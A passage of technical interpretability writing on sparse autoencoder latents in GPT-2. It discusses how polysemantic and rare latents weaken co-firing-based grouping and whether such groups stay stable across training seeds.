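Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround. Many latents respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the couplings, and a group can be no better than the latents in it. Rare latents are also a problem. Two independent latents that each fire on 0.18% of tokens, the average for unstable latents in GPT-2, would fire together on only about three tokens in a million. Finding no joint firings in a million tokens is therefore weak evidence that two such latents exclude each other, especially when there are millions of pairs to check.

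They also haven't shown that the groups themselves recur across seeds. A researcher could test this by finding the groups in two SAEs trained with different seeds and measuring the angles between the subspaces the groups span. Jerpelea and Ananthram's block-sparse featurizers build groups into the dictionary from the start, but some shapes got their own block in only some runs, so groups can depend on the seed as well.
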